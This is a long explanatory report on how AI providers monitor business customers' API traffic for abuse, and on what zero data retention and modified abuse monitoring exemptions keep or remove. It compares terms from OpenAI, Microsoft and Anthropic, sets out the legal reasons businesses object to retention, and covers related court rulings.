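# Abuse monitoring exemptions and zero data retention for business customers of AI models

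## How providers check, log and review AI requests

In abuse monitoring, a company that sells access to AI models checks its customers' traffic to find people who break its usage rules. Software does most of the checking, and staff read some of what it flags. For this purpose, the provider normally keeps prompts (what the customer sends) and outputs (what the model sends back) for a limited time, often 30 days.

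Some business customers are exempt from part of this checking, logging and review. Under the best-known exemption, zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering, with stated exceptions. Another exemption, modified abuse monitoring, is a setting that requires approval and keeps the customer's content out of the records the provider searches for misuse. OpenAI and Microsoft both offer a setting by that name, but the details differ. Following an ordinary request, with no exemption, makes it easier to see what an exemption removes.

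### Developer, host, customer and end user

Businesses mostly reach AI models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to the provider's servers and receive text back. Each exchange can involve four parties. The developer trains the model, and the host runs it on its servers. The customer is the business that holds the account, and the end users are the people who use what the customer has built, whether staff or members of the public.

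The company that develops a model may also host it. A business that buys GPT models directly from OpenAI deals with OpenAI in both roles. If the business buys them through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, Microsoft is the host. Microsoft promises Azure customers that their prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI, and the models on Azure do not interact with any service that OpenAI operates, so Microsoft does the abuse monitoring.

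### One request, from prompt to suspension

An insurer might build an assistant on Azure to summarise injury claims. A claims handler could then paste in a medical report and ask for a summary.

Real-time classifiers, which are models used only to rate text, score each prompt as it passes through and can block it immediately. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists four main categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four severity levels, from safe to high. Optional classifiers give a yes-or-no result for other things, such as jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. Customers can set the severity thresholds themselves, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter partly or fully off.

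If the medical report scores above the insurer's threshold for violence, the assistant gets an error code instead of a summary. If the prompt passes, the model writes its answer and the classifiers score that too. A blocked answer usually comes back empty, with a label giving the reason. If the assistant shows text as the model writes it, the claims handler may already have read part of the answer by the time a classifier detects a problem and the text stops.

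Microsoft does not store prompts or outputs for real-time filtering, so the filter can work for customers whose data Microsoft has agreed not to keep. But when the filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the only sign is an error message inside the response that the customer's software has to look for. If a copy were stored, someone could at least check it afterwards.

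Microsoft describes its hosted models as stateless, meaning that they do not store prompts or answers. The systems around a model hold any records, and the important one for catching misuse is the abuse monitoring log. OpenAI says these logs may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier results. It generates them by default for API use and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if longer storage is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

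A mid-2024 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* stated that Microsoft stored all prompts and generated content for up to thirty days. The 2026 version no longer gives a number of days. It describes a data store, divided by customer and located in the customer's chosen geography, that holds prompts and outputs for human review.

The next stage is to look for patterns across requests. A single flagged prompt is weak evidence of misuse, especially from an insurer that handles injury reports all day. Microsoft uses algorithms and rules of thumb to score an account's behaviour over time, based on four factors: how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether the trend is rising and whether the conduct looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score. A claims handler who triggers the violence filter twice a week would presumably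 score lower than one who spends an afternoon rewording the same refused question. Cross-request detection, which finds misuse by comparing many requests, works only if the provider keeps some data from earlier requests, whether the text or only the scores.

Flagged material, or a sample of it, then goes to review. The first reviewer is usually another AI model. Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* records that the company made review by a language model the default in November 2024 and kept human review for cases where it was "necessary and appropriate". The model checks the prompts and outputs to confirm or reject the earlier finding, and the monitoring system does not store the data processed in this step. A person reviews the material when the automated result for a complicated case is too uncertain, or when automated review is unavailable.

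Microsoft restricts that human review fairly tightly:

- Only authorised Microsoft employees may do it, and only on content that the system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern.
- They work from Secure Access Workstations, which are locked-down computers for sensitive tasks.
- A team manager has to approve access when the need arises ("just-in-time" approval), so reviewers have no standing permission to read customer data.
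- They retrieve material by the ID number of a particular request.
- For services that a customer runs in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are in the European Economic Area as well.

These controls address the concern that a curious employee at the provider might read a company's files, but they don't help a customer that has no right to let an outside firm hold the text.

If the review confirms abuse above a threshold, Microsoft emails the customer. The customer then normally has a chance to explain what happened, or to fix it and prevent it from happening again. In severe or repeated cases, Microsoft may skip this step, and it can suspend or end the customer's access.

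The email goes to the insurer, which is responsible for finding the offender, who may be one claims handler among thousands. *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) announced a preview of a Microsoft tool that can help by giving customers information about which of their own end users may be abusive.

All of this comes from Microsoft's account of its own process. The account describes the order of the stages but gives no numerical thresholds for abuse and no count of customers warned or suspended, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much misuse each stage catches.

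### Logs, saved content and training data

People who ask what an AI company does with their data are often thinking only of training. In a March post on Microsoft's help forum, *Azure OpenAI data restrictions?*, Rigsby (2023) asked for written confirmation that Microsoft would not use his company's uploads to train its model. The moderator who replied also explained logging and human review, which Rigsby had not asked about. A promise not to train on data does not rule out either practice.

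There is also a kind of storage that has nothing to do with misuse. Application state is content that the provider stores because a feature needs it, such as a saved conversation or an uploaded file. On Azure this material sits in the customer's own part of the cloud, apart from the abuse monitoring store, and the customer can delete it at any time. OpenAI keeps a similar separation and publishes the terms for each feature of its API. A few of them, as they stood in November 2026:

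| OpenAI API feature | Training by default | Abuse monitoring log | Application state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat completions (ordinary text requests) | No | 30 days | None, with some exceptions |
| Saved conversations | No | Until deleted | Until deleted |
| Uploaded files | No | 30 days | Until deleted |
| Fine-tuning (adapting a model to the customer's data) | No | 30 days | Until deleted |
| Audio transcription | No | None | None |

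Retention periods for monitoring logs and application state can vary independently. A file that a customer uploads and never deletes stays in application state indefinitely, while the monitoring log lasts 30 days. An exemption that empties the log may leave the file in place, which is one reason that "zero data retention" may not mean the provider stores nothing.

The 30-day retention period is also not a guaranteed maximum. When The New York Times and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI asked a court to make the company keep all user content indefinitely, OpenAI told its API customers that the demand affected them unless they sent their requests under a ZDR agreement. This is a strong practical argument for ZDR for a company's lawyers, regardless of how they judge the risk of a reviewer reading the company's data.

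### How the exemptions began

In January 2023, providers controlled business use mainly through checks made before the first request. Microsoft made its OpenAI service generally available that month but still required developers to apply for access and describe what they meant to build. Content filters then screened the traffic, and if Microsoft confirmed a violation, it might ask the developer to take action. OpenAI reviewed customers' applications before they launched.

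On March 1, 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* that it would no longer use API data for training unless a customer opted in. Until then, it could use the data unless the customer had opted out. OpenAI also set a default retention period of 30 days, "with options for stricter retention depending on user needs", and dropped its pre-launch review, crediting better automated monitoring for the change.

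With that last change, OpenAI gave up a check on customers before they started and relied more on monitoring them afterwards. Yet on the same day it offered some of them a way to avoid that monitoring. Gizmodo (2023) quoted a tweet in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the 30-day policy and added that the company was "open to less on a case-by-case basis".

Under OpenAI's *API data usage policies* (2023), a limited number of authorised employees, and specialised outside contractors bound to confidentiality, could view stored data only to investigate suspected abuse. Enterprise customers whose uses had a "low likelihood of misuse" could ask OpenAI not to store their API data at all, even for safety monitoring. OpenAI reserved the right to keep using classifiers to flag suspicious content. Today's exemption keeps much of this original form, in which requests are checked in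 real time but not stored.

Microsoft had described a similar arrangement six days earlier. In *How does Azure Open AI handles user input data?* (Zhu, 2023), a Microsoft employee who wanted to run customer profiles and system logs through the service asked about it on the company's help forum. A moderator replied on February 23 that some customers in highly regulated industries handle sensitive data for low-risk purposes. Because of internal policy or the law, these customers either do not want Microsoft to process that data for abuse detection or have no right to allow it. Microsoft would let them apply to opt out of both logging and human review. A month later, the moderator told Rigsby that once Microsoft approves a customer and stores nothing, human review is "no longer feasible".

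The trade press was covering the arrangement by the end of June 2023. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* (2023) reported that Microsoft stored customers' prompts for 30 days, that its employees reviewed flagged prompts, and that organisations that objected could fill out a form.

Both companies had justified the exemption by reviewing the customer and the intended use and judging the chance of misuse to be low. In granting it, they gave up the means of checking later. This is reasonable for an insurer that summarises claims, but it offers less assurance about every employee who will ever hold a login, or about a thief who gets the insurer's access key. Microsoft did not always apply the exemption. In August 2024, when it let customers try a new version of GPT-4o in an early test area, it kept abuse monitoring on for everyone there, including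 customers already approved for the modified setting.

When these terms first appeared, the models on sale were GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries. Developers of much stronger models now publish safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards a model needs once it reaches set levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. These safeguards commonly include monitoring customer traffic.

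Microsoft concedes that its detection of abuse "may be less accurate" without human review. OpenAI wrote in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that the checks compatible with ZDR had so far judged each interaction on its own, while some serious risks may show only across several. If a developer justifies selling a dangerous model partly by its monitoring, that justification may not hold for customers whose past requests nobody can look up.

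## What zero data retention promises and what it leaves out

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer zero data retention, with different exceptions, and buyers often expect more than either company promises. *Microsoft Employees Might Review* (eDiscovery Today, 2024) cites a LinkedIn author, Casey, who had assumed that relying on Microsoft for business AI was the same as relying on it for cloud storage, but wrote "I was wrong" after reading the fine print on abuse monitoring.

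### Five promises that buyers confuse

Buyers commonly run five promises together:

- No training on the data: the provider does not use prompts and outputs to improve its models.
- No human review: nobody who works for the provider reads them, though software still may.
- No content in the abuse monitoring log: the provider leaves prompts and outputs out of that log, though it may still record other things, such as scores.
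- No application state: the provider stores no content for product features.
- No storage of any kind: once the answer has gone out, no trace of the request stays on the provider's machines, including scores and temporary copies.

An exemption adds no protection against training, because all three companies already promise not to train on ordinary business customers' data without permission. None of the three promises to avoid all storage. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines zero data retention as not storing prompts or responses "at rest" after the API returns its answer. Data at rest is data on a disk or in other lasting storage, so the definition still allows copies in working memory.

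The exemptions differ mainly on the other three promises. In the table, "flagged images" are images that software has marked as possible child sexual abuse material, and an endpoint is the part of an API that handles one type of request.

| Promise | OpenAI modified abuse monitoring | OpenAI ZDR | Microsoft modified abuse monitoring | Anthropic ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Yes, by default | Yes, by default | Yes, by default | Yes, by default |
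| No human review | Follows from the empty log, apart from flagged images | Yes, apart from flagged images | Yes | No separate promise; flagged content may stay |
| No content in the abuse monitoring log | Yes, apart from flagged images | Yes, apart from flagged images | Yes | Yes, apart from flagged content |
| No application state | No | Only on eligible endpoints | No | Only for eligible features |
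| No storage of any kind | No | No | No | No |

OpenAI's two settings have the same effect on the log but differ in how they treat application state. The Responses API, an endpoint for conversations and tool use, normally stores each response for at least 30 days. Under ZDR, OpenAI keeps the storage option off even if the customer's software tries to turn it on. Under modified abuse monitoring, the option still works and the customer keeps every feature of the platform. This setting may suit a company that only wants to keep its prompts away from reviewers. A company that has promised its clients that outside firms will keep no copies needs ZDR and has to avoid the endpoints that ZDR does not cover.

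Microsoft's setting resembles OpenAI's modified abuse monitoring more than it resembles ZDR. It stops human review and storage for abuse monitoring, but features that save content still do so. Approved customers can check the technical description of their Azure resource, which shows a "ContentLogging" attribute with the value "false" when logging is off. The attribute is absent when logging is on. This check confirms how Microsoft has configured the account, which is useful if an approval form was lost, but it doesn't verify what data Microsoft holds.

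Anthropic's default terms are less clear. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* states that Anthropic automatically deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but the developer documentation describes conversation content as "not retained by default" except for certain models. ZDR is a separate arrangement that a customer has to request and Anthropic has to approve, though a buyer who read only the developer documentation might conclude that every customer already has something like it.

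An agreement may also cover less of a company than its staff assume. OpenAI lets an approved customer choose a setting for each project, including "None". Anthropic enables ZDR for each organisation separately and does not automatically extend it to others under the same account. Its ZDR also excludes the Claude Console, the website where developers manage their accounts and try out prompts, so it does not cover a real insurance claim that an engineer pastes into the Console's playground.

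### Checks that continue without stored content

Real-time classifiers still run on requests that are exempt from storage, and customers with ZDR may see more of their requests blocked. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company monitors use of its strongest cybersecurity models for suspicious activity and can temporarily withdraw access when an account passes certain thresholds. For ZDR customers, it also blocks individual requests, which can cut off an answer partway through. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but the likely reason is that it cannot later review requests it has not stored.

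The thresholds also apply to customers with zero data retention (ZDR), so enough suspicious activity can cause one end user, or the whole organisation, to lose access to the model. OpenAI's two exemptions remove "customer content" from the abuse monitoring logs. The company does not say that it also removes classifier results, so a ZDR customer should probably assume that some record of flagged requests remains, though not their text.

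A customer who thinks a block was a mistake has to supply the missing context. OpenAI asks for the exact safety message, the time of the request, the request ID if available, and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed.

Anthropic is more explicit about what it keeps. Under a ZDR agreement, it still retains the results of its User Safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. Its general terms allow it to keep the scores of flagged chats for up to seven years and set no separate period for ZDR customers. A score does not reproduce the prompt, but it could still show that a particular company sent something resembling, say, a malware request on a particular day.

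Under modified abuse monitoring, Microsoft may still automatically review prompts and outputs as they pass through. If these checks suggest severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access. It may also ask the customer to accept abuse monitoring with human review, to reduce the risk of further limits. The customer can refuse in order to keep its prompts private, but it may then lose the service.

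Microsoft may make weaker promises about features it offers as previews, before general release. It reserves the right to store customer data and outputs from previews of generative AI features in Azure, and to let authorised employees review what its systems flag, unless a feature's documentation provides otherwise. A bank with an approved exemption would therefore need to check the documentation for each preview before sending real data.

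### Exceptions for misuse and for the law

The broadest exception to Anthropic's ZDR is for flagged content. If the company's automated trust and safety systems flag a chat or session, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, compared with 30 days for ordinary, unflagged API traffic.

Anthropic has changed the wording of this exception. The June 2026 version of *API and data retention* allowed retention "to combat Usage Policy violations and malicious uses", and tied the two-year period to sessions flagged for such a violation. By November the text required only that automated systems had flagged the data. The practice may not have changed, since software did the flagging in both versions, but the newer wording clearly covers data flagged by mistake. If a hospital asked about a nerve agent in order to treat a patient, the question could stay on file for two years because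 a classifier wrongly flagged it.

OpenAI handles suspected misuse customer by customer, under an arrangement it calls Safety Retention. After notifying a customer in writing, it can make particular models ineligible for zero data retention or modified abuse monitoring for that customer, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store, and let staff read, any content its classifiers flag in the customer's use of those models. It handles other content as it normally would.

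OpenAI's advance notice protects a legitimate customer better than Anthropic's public terms do, because the customer can stop sending sensitive material or move it elsewhere. But it could also warn a customer who is misusing the model. Anthropic's approach preserves the suspicious session, whereas OpenAI's can capture only what the customer sends after the notice.

Both companies also make exceptions for legal obligations, including court orders to preserve data. By default, Anthropic does not offer ZDR for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. When Amazon or Google hosts Claude on its own cloud, that company's retention terms apply instead of Anthropic's.

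The most firmly established legal exception is for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI scans images and files for it as customers submit them. If a classifier detects a possible match, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review and reporting, even if the customer has zero data retention.

US law explains part of what zero data retention leaves out. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a provider that gains actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the CyberTipline, a service of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The provider must then preserve the reported content for one year. Congress extended this period from 90 days and allowed providers to keep the material longer voluntarily, including other content mixed in with it.

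However, the statute does not require providers to monitor users or proactively scan content, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*. OpenAI chooses to scan, and the duty to report begins once it knows what it has found. A customer could in theory negotiate over the scanning, but no contract can release the provider from reporting what it knows about.

### Temporary copies and features outside the exemption

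Some copies last only minutes or hours. With prompt caching, a provider saves a model's calculations on a long piece of text so that the model doesn't have to repeat them when the next request starts with the same text. OpenAI may store these calculations in encrypted form for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model. Anthropic keeps its equivalent in memory for a set time before deleting it. Both caches are derived from the prompt, though neither contains it as readable text.

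OpenAI and Anthropic use different criteria for ZDR eligibility. OpenAI stores generated audio for an hour so that a spoken conversation can continue, but counts the endpoint as eligible for ZDR, with limitations. Anthropic's message threads feature holds a conversation in encrypted memory for no more than an hour after its last use and never writes it to lasting storage, yet Anthropic classes the feature as outside ZDR. A buyer can therefore learn little about which company keeps less data by comparing their lists of eligible features.

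Zero data retention does not cover some items because the providers do not count them as customer content. One is the schema, a template that specifies the fields an answer should contain. Anthropic caches schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use. It warns customers who handle medical records not to put patient information in schemas, because cached schemas lack the protection that prompts get. In its rules on where it stores data, OpenAI classifies schemas as "system data", along with billing records and usage statistics.

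Larger features need lasting storage to work at all. A batch, for example, is a large set of requests that the provider processes later, so it has to keep them in the meantime. These are some of the retention periods that apply to a customer with ZDR:

| What remains | Provider | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Generated audio | OpenAI | 1 hour |
| Cached calculations from a prompt | OpenAI | Up to 24 hours |
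| Schema for an answer | Anthropic | Up to 24 hours after last use |
| Batch of requests | Anthropic | 29 days |
| Files and data from running code on Anthropic's servers | Anthropic | Up to 30 days |
| Saved conversation | OpenAI | Until deleted |
| Flagged prompts and outputs | Anthropic | Up to 2 years |

Anthropic does not block ZDR customers from using features their agreement doesn't cover. It treats such use as the customer's choice to forgo ZDR for that data. Customers under its separate arrangement for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, can't call most ineligible features, because the API returns an error that names the feature. ZDR customers have to build that safeguard themselves or rely on every developer to check the list of covered features.

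### Four hard cases

#### A ZDR customer uploads a file

Suppose the insurer's software uploads a medical report through OpenAI's file endpoint so that several later requests can use it. The endpoint is not eligible for ZDR, so the report stays in OpenAI's storage until the insurer deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the insurer set. Anthropic treats files in much the same way. On Azure, the report is encrypted and stays in the insurer's own part of Microsoft's cloud until the insurer deletes it.

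OpenAI removes items created with its Assistants feature from its servers 30 days after the customer deletes them. If the customer never deletes them, OpenAI keeps them indefinitely.

The insurer could avoid most of this by putting the report inside the request. Anthropic covers PDFs sent this way under ZDR and stores neither the document nor the answer afterwards unless a safety system flags them. However, the software has to send the whole file again with each request, which is slower and more awkward.

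#### An agent calls a third-party server

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, often with outside tools. Many agents connect to those tools through servers that follow a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The insurer's agent might send a claimant's name and date of birth to a company that looks up medical records.

That company now holds the query and keeps it for as long as its own policy allows. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude data held by third parties from their promises. The AI provider's own copy depends on how the agent makes the call:

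- With OpenAI's tool for remote MCP servers, the request runs through an endpoint that ZDR covers, so OpenAI does not keep the text, subject to the usual limits.
- Anthropic's MCP connector is not eligible for ZDR. Anthropic keeps the data under its standard policy, which for API traffic normally means up to 30 days.
- If the insurer's own software contacts the records company and pastes the result into an ordinary request to Claude, the request stays within Anthropic's ZDR.

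The records company receives a copy of the claimant's details in all three versions. A lawyer who reviewed only the agreement with the AI provider would miss that copy, which may well be kept the longest.

#### A classifier wrongly flags an image

If a children's clinic with ZDR sends OpenAI a photograph of a rash and the classifier marks it as possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps the photograph and a person looks at it. This is the only case in which OpenAI's ordinary ZDR terms allow its staff to see a customer's content without the customer's agreement. OpenAI publishes no retention period for images that the reviewer clears. If the reviewer wrongly judges the photograph to be apparent abuse material, OpenAI reports it, and the one-year preservation period begins.

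The chance of such a mistake depends on the method. Hash matching compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse material, so it will rarely flag a new, innocent photograph. Classifiers judge images that nobody has catalogued, and could easily mistake a medical picture of an undressed child for abuse material. OpenAI (2025) described using Safer, a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn, along with blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation.

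Anthropic uses both methods on the services it runs itself. In the second half of 2025, it reported 5,005 pieces of content to the national center and reversed about 1,700 account bans after roughly 52,000 appeals. Those appeals concerned bans of every kind, so the clinic can't use them to work out an error rate for images, and no such rate has been published.

A recent court decision gives providers little reason to hold back a doubtful report. In a footnote to *United States v. Lowers*, a federal appeals court stated that the reporting duties should be read broadly (summarised in ZwillGen, 2026). The court also held that constitutional limits on government searches still apply to content a provider has reported, even if the user had agreed to let the provider scan it. The clinic therefore keeps some protection against the police, but ZDR does not protect it from the provider's own review.

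#### A product's maker holds the agreement

A law firm might subscribe to a contract-review product built on OpenAI's API. The product's maker has ZDR and advertises it. When a lawyer at the firm submits a contract, OpenAI processes the text but does not keep it, with the exceptions already described.

OpenAI's ZDR does not stop the maker from saving the contract, the lawyer's questions and the answers on its own servers for as long as its terms with the law firm allow. OpenAI makes customers with either exemption responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, so a careful maker may decide to monitor use of the product and keep its own logs. The firm's text would then be stored by a small software company instead of OpenAI, perhaps with weaker security and fewer rules about who may read it.

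OpenAI may also hold a little information about the lawyer. It recommends that makers include a stable identifier for the end user in every request, scrambled to hide the person's name or email address. OpenAI can then block one person instead of the whole product. It currently cannot unblock an individual identifier, so a block could remain after every copy of the prompt that caused it has been deleted.

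Anthropic has a comparable feature called user profiles, where a maker can store information about its customers. The profiles contain no prompts or outputs, but ZDR doesn't cover them, and Anthropic keeps them until the maker deletes them.

If the law firm has its own ZDR agreement with Anthropic, that agreement does not cover its lawyers' use of a product that runs on someone else's account. The product maker's agreement applies instead. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that certain products built on Claude may offer ZDR for some of Anthropic's most capable models to their own eligible business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. The firm would need to ask the maker whether its subscription includes that option and what the maker itself stores.

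## Why businesses refuse to let providers keep their data

In June 2026 Anthropic made 30-day data retention a condition of using its most capable models, and many business customers objected. Most of the relevant laws allow such storage under certain conditions, although some press coverage treated it as illegal. Businesses that refuse outright more often do so because of a contract, their own policy or a judge's order in one lawsuit than because of a law.

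| Ground for refusing | Does the law forbid 30-day retention? | Where a flat refusal usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection | No fixed limit, but storage needs a purpose, a contract and a legal basis | Company policy; sometimes the law itself, for health data |
| US health privacy | No, if the provider has signed the required agreement | The terms of that agreement |
| Legal privilege | No, but the provider's terms can weaken a claim to confidentiality | Court orders in single cases; promises to clients |
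| Non-public financial information | No, if the firm supervises the provider | Rules on who may see the information |
| Trade secrets | No, if the owner takes reasonable care | Confidentiality agreements |
| Promises to clients | Only by enforcing the promise | The contract |
| Approving another data holder | No, though regulators expect checks | Internal policy and cost |

### European data protection law

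The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, so it does not cover a chip design. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) is therefore too broad in claiming that regulated firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates GDPR, and it cites no provision. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* is more accurate in calling retention by the provider "awkward to sign off".

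Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, but the article sets no specific number of days. A provider that keeps insurance claims for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse has a purpose and an end date, though a regulator could still ask why ten days would not be enough.

Article 28 covers processors, which are companies that handle personal data on someone else's behalf. It requires the insurer to have a written contract with its AI provider. The provider may use the claims only on the insurer's documented instructions, and must delete or return them when the service ends. The provider can keep a 30-day log under these rules if the instructions allow it.

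The harder problem is that the insurer wants a claim summarized, while the provider keeps the log to catch customers who break its rules. Under GDPR, a processor that sets its own purposes becomes responsible for that processing and needs its own legal basis. Preventing misuse could count as a "legitimate interest", which is enough for ordinary personal data but not for medical reports, which Article 9 allows companies to process only on narrower grounds. The insurer's lawyers could therefore have a sound legal objection to a log of injury claims, but a much weaker one to a log of staff rotas.

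### US health privacy law

Under HIPAA, a hospital or health insurer that lets another company handle patient records must first sign a business associate agreement with it, which limits what the company may do with the records. HHS, the US health department, applies this rule even to a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key to decrypt them. It exempts services that, like the post, only transmit data and store it only as needed to transmit it.

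An AI provider processes text to write an answer rather than only transmitting it. A hospital with zero data retention therefore almost certainly still needs a business associate agreement, so the exemption saves it less legal work than its lawyers might expect.

The main rule on retention is that the agreement must require the cloud company to return or destroy patient records when the contract ends, where feasible, according to HHS's guidance page *Do the HIPAA Rules require a CSP to maintain ePHI*. If another law requires the company to keep the records longer, the agreement's protections must continue. The guidance does not bar storage during the contract.

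HIPAA Journal reports that Oregon Health & Science University settled for $2.7 million after investigators found that it had stored patient data on a Google-based cloud platform without a business associate agreement. Hospitals can also write retention periods into their service contracts, so a compliance officer who says that HIPAA forbids a 30-day log may be describing a term in the hospital's own contract.

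### Legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege lets clients keep confidential communications with their lawyers out of court. A client can lose the privilege by sharing those communications with an outsider, and a court might see a copy on an AI provider's servers as sharing.

A New York case gave this worry some support. Bradley Heppner, a company executive under investigation for fraud, had used Claude to write reports on his defence strategy. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that the privilege did not cover them because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner had used it without his lawyers' direction. The judge also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because the privacy policy that Claude's users accept let Anthropic collect the text, train on it and disclose it to third parties,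 including regulators.

ZDR would not have kept these documents from the government, since the agents took them from Heppner's home. The provider's terms mattered because they undercut his claim to confidentiality. The terms for business customers restrict the provider more, for example by banning training on customer data. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that the ruling left open what happens when lawyers use AI themselves, when the tool is not public, or when the provider has a different privacy policy.

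In March 2026, a federal court in Colorado took a more protective view in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), where both sides appeared to be using AI in the litigation. The court held that a party does not automatically lose protection for its litigation materials by preparing them with a consumer AI tool, according to National Law Review's *A Third Court Addresses AI Privilege and Protective Order Issues* (2026).

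The same court set conditions for putting confidential case information into any AI system (text reproduced in Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). The contract must prohibit the provider from storing or using inputs to train its model, and from passing them to third parties unless the service requires it. It must also let the party delete the information on request.

A 30-day misuse log seems to comply with the rule on training, but it may violate the rule on deletion. OpenAI (2025) stated in a filing in another case that API customers could not ask it to delete specific entries from its standard log. With ZDR, there is normally nothing to delete. For a lawyer bound by an order like this one, the deletion rule is a better reason to insist on ZDR than anything in *Heppner*.

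Some courts go further. The law firm Fredrikson describes a July 2025 order in Minnesota that barred the parties from uploading confidential data to any generative AI platform, even with ZDR. The order applies only to that lawsuit.

Lawyers also have a professional duty of confidentiality, separate from privilege. The American Bar Association's model rules require "reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorised disclosure and set no limit on how long a supplier may store a file.

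### Financial information and trade secrets

Banks worry about who might read the log as well as where it is stored. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports what the company heard from more than 100 businesses, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important to the financial system. Many said that any human review of flagged material must be done by their own staff. Their rules tightly restrict who may see privileged documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and their own reviewers already have the training and clearance.

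An investment bank might ask a model to check the terms of an unannounced merger. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires listed companies and their advisers to keep lists of the people working for them who have access to inside information, and the bank would struggle to add an unnamed reviewer at an AI company to its list. A provider would not break insider-trading law just by holding the terms in a log, because that law punishes people who trade on such information or tip off someone who does.

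The US Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule requires lenders and other non-bank firms to protect consumers' financial records. A firm must choose suppliers capable of protecting the records, bind them by contract to do so and reassess them periodically. The firm generally has up to two years after last using a record to dispose of it, so when a provider keeps logs for 30 days, supervising the provider is more of a concern than the retention period.

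US trade secret law protects a secret only if its owner takes "reasonable measures" to keep it, and sharing it with a supplier under a confidentiality agreement normally meets that test. The owner may still refuse to let a provider keep the data, because a court can award damages for a leaked formula but cannot make it secret again.

### Promises to clients and the cost of another vendor

Many companies that buy AI models handle other people's data. OpenAI's filing gives the example of legal research services, which send their customers' questions through OpenAI's API and rely on the company's retention terms when dealing with those customers. If one of these services had promised law firms that no AI provider would store their questions, it would breach that promise as soon as a question entered a 30-day log, even if privacy laws allowed the log.

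Businesses can change such promises, but doing so is slow. Anthropic's customers told it that adding another "trusted data vendor" meant notifying all of their own customers and updating contracts. These businesses also have internal requirements for storing and auditing sensitive data.

Some of this work has a legal basis. Under GDPR, a company that processes data for clients needs their authorisation before it brings in another processor, which in practice often means notifying them and letting them object. But an AI provider is already a processor even with ZDR, so the company should have told its clients about it from the start. In joint guidance from 2023, US banking regulators likewise expect banks to investigate suppliers, negotiate suitable contracts and monitor them in proportion to the risk. A supplier that stores data will usually need closer checks than one that deletes it at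 once, but the guidance doesn't prohibit banks from using one.

In announcing its alternative, OpenAI said that for many organisations retention requirements conflict with "their security obligations or commitments to the people they serve". It did not say that the law forbids retention, even though it stood to win customers from Anthropic over the issue. Unlike a statute, a commitment to clients is something a company can renegotiate, though it may lose some clients by doing so.

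### Theft of stored logs

AI logs are an unusually valuable target for thieves because employees paste in whatever they are working on. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it, but Wiz did not establish whether anyone else had copied the contents.

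Someone who copies a 30-day log gets a month of a company's work at once. Under zero data retention, an intruder would have to capture requests as the provider processes them, and would miss everything already deleted. The customer's own copies remain exposed in either case.

### The New York Times preservation order

A court can make a provider keep data that it would have deleted. The New York Times, eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting are suing OpenAI over copyright. They allege, among other things, that people use ChatGPT to read their articles without paying. They argued that these users would be more likely to delete their chats, and that OpenAI's routine deletions could therefore destroy evidence.

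Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order wholesale preservation in January 2025. But on May 13, she ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or privacy laws might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

Customers fared differently depending on what they had bought:

- **ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team:** OpenAI had to keep their chats, including deleted ones.
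- **The ordinary API:** OpenAI had to keep prompts and outputs past the usual 30 days, with no end date.
- **The API with ZDR:** the order had no effect, because OpenAI had stored nothing.
- **ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu:** the order did not affect them. The court clarified at a hearing on May 27 that it excluded Enterprise.

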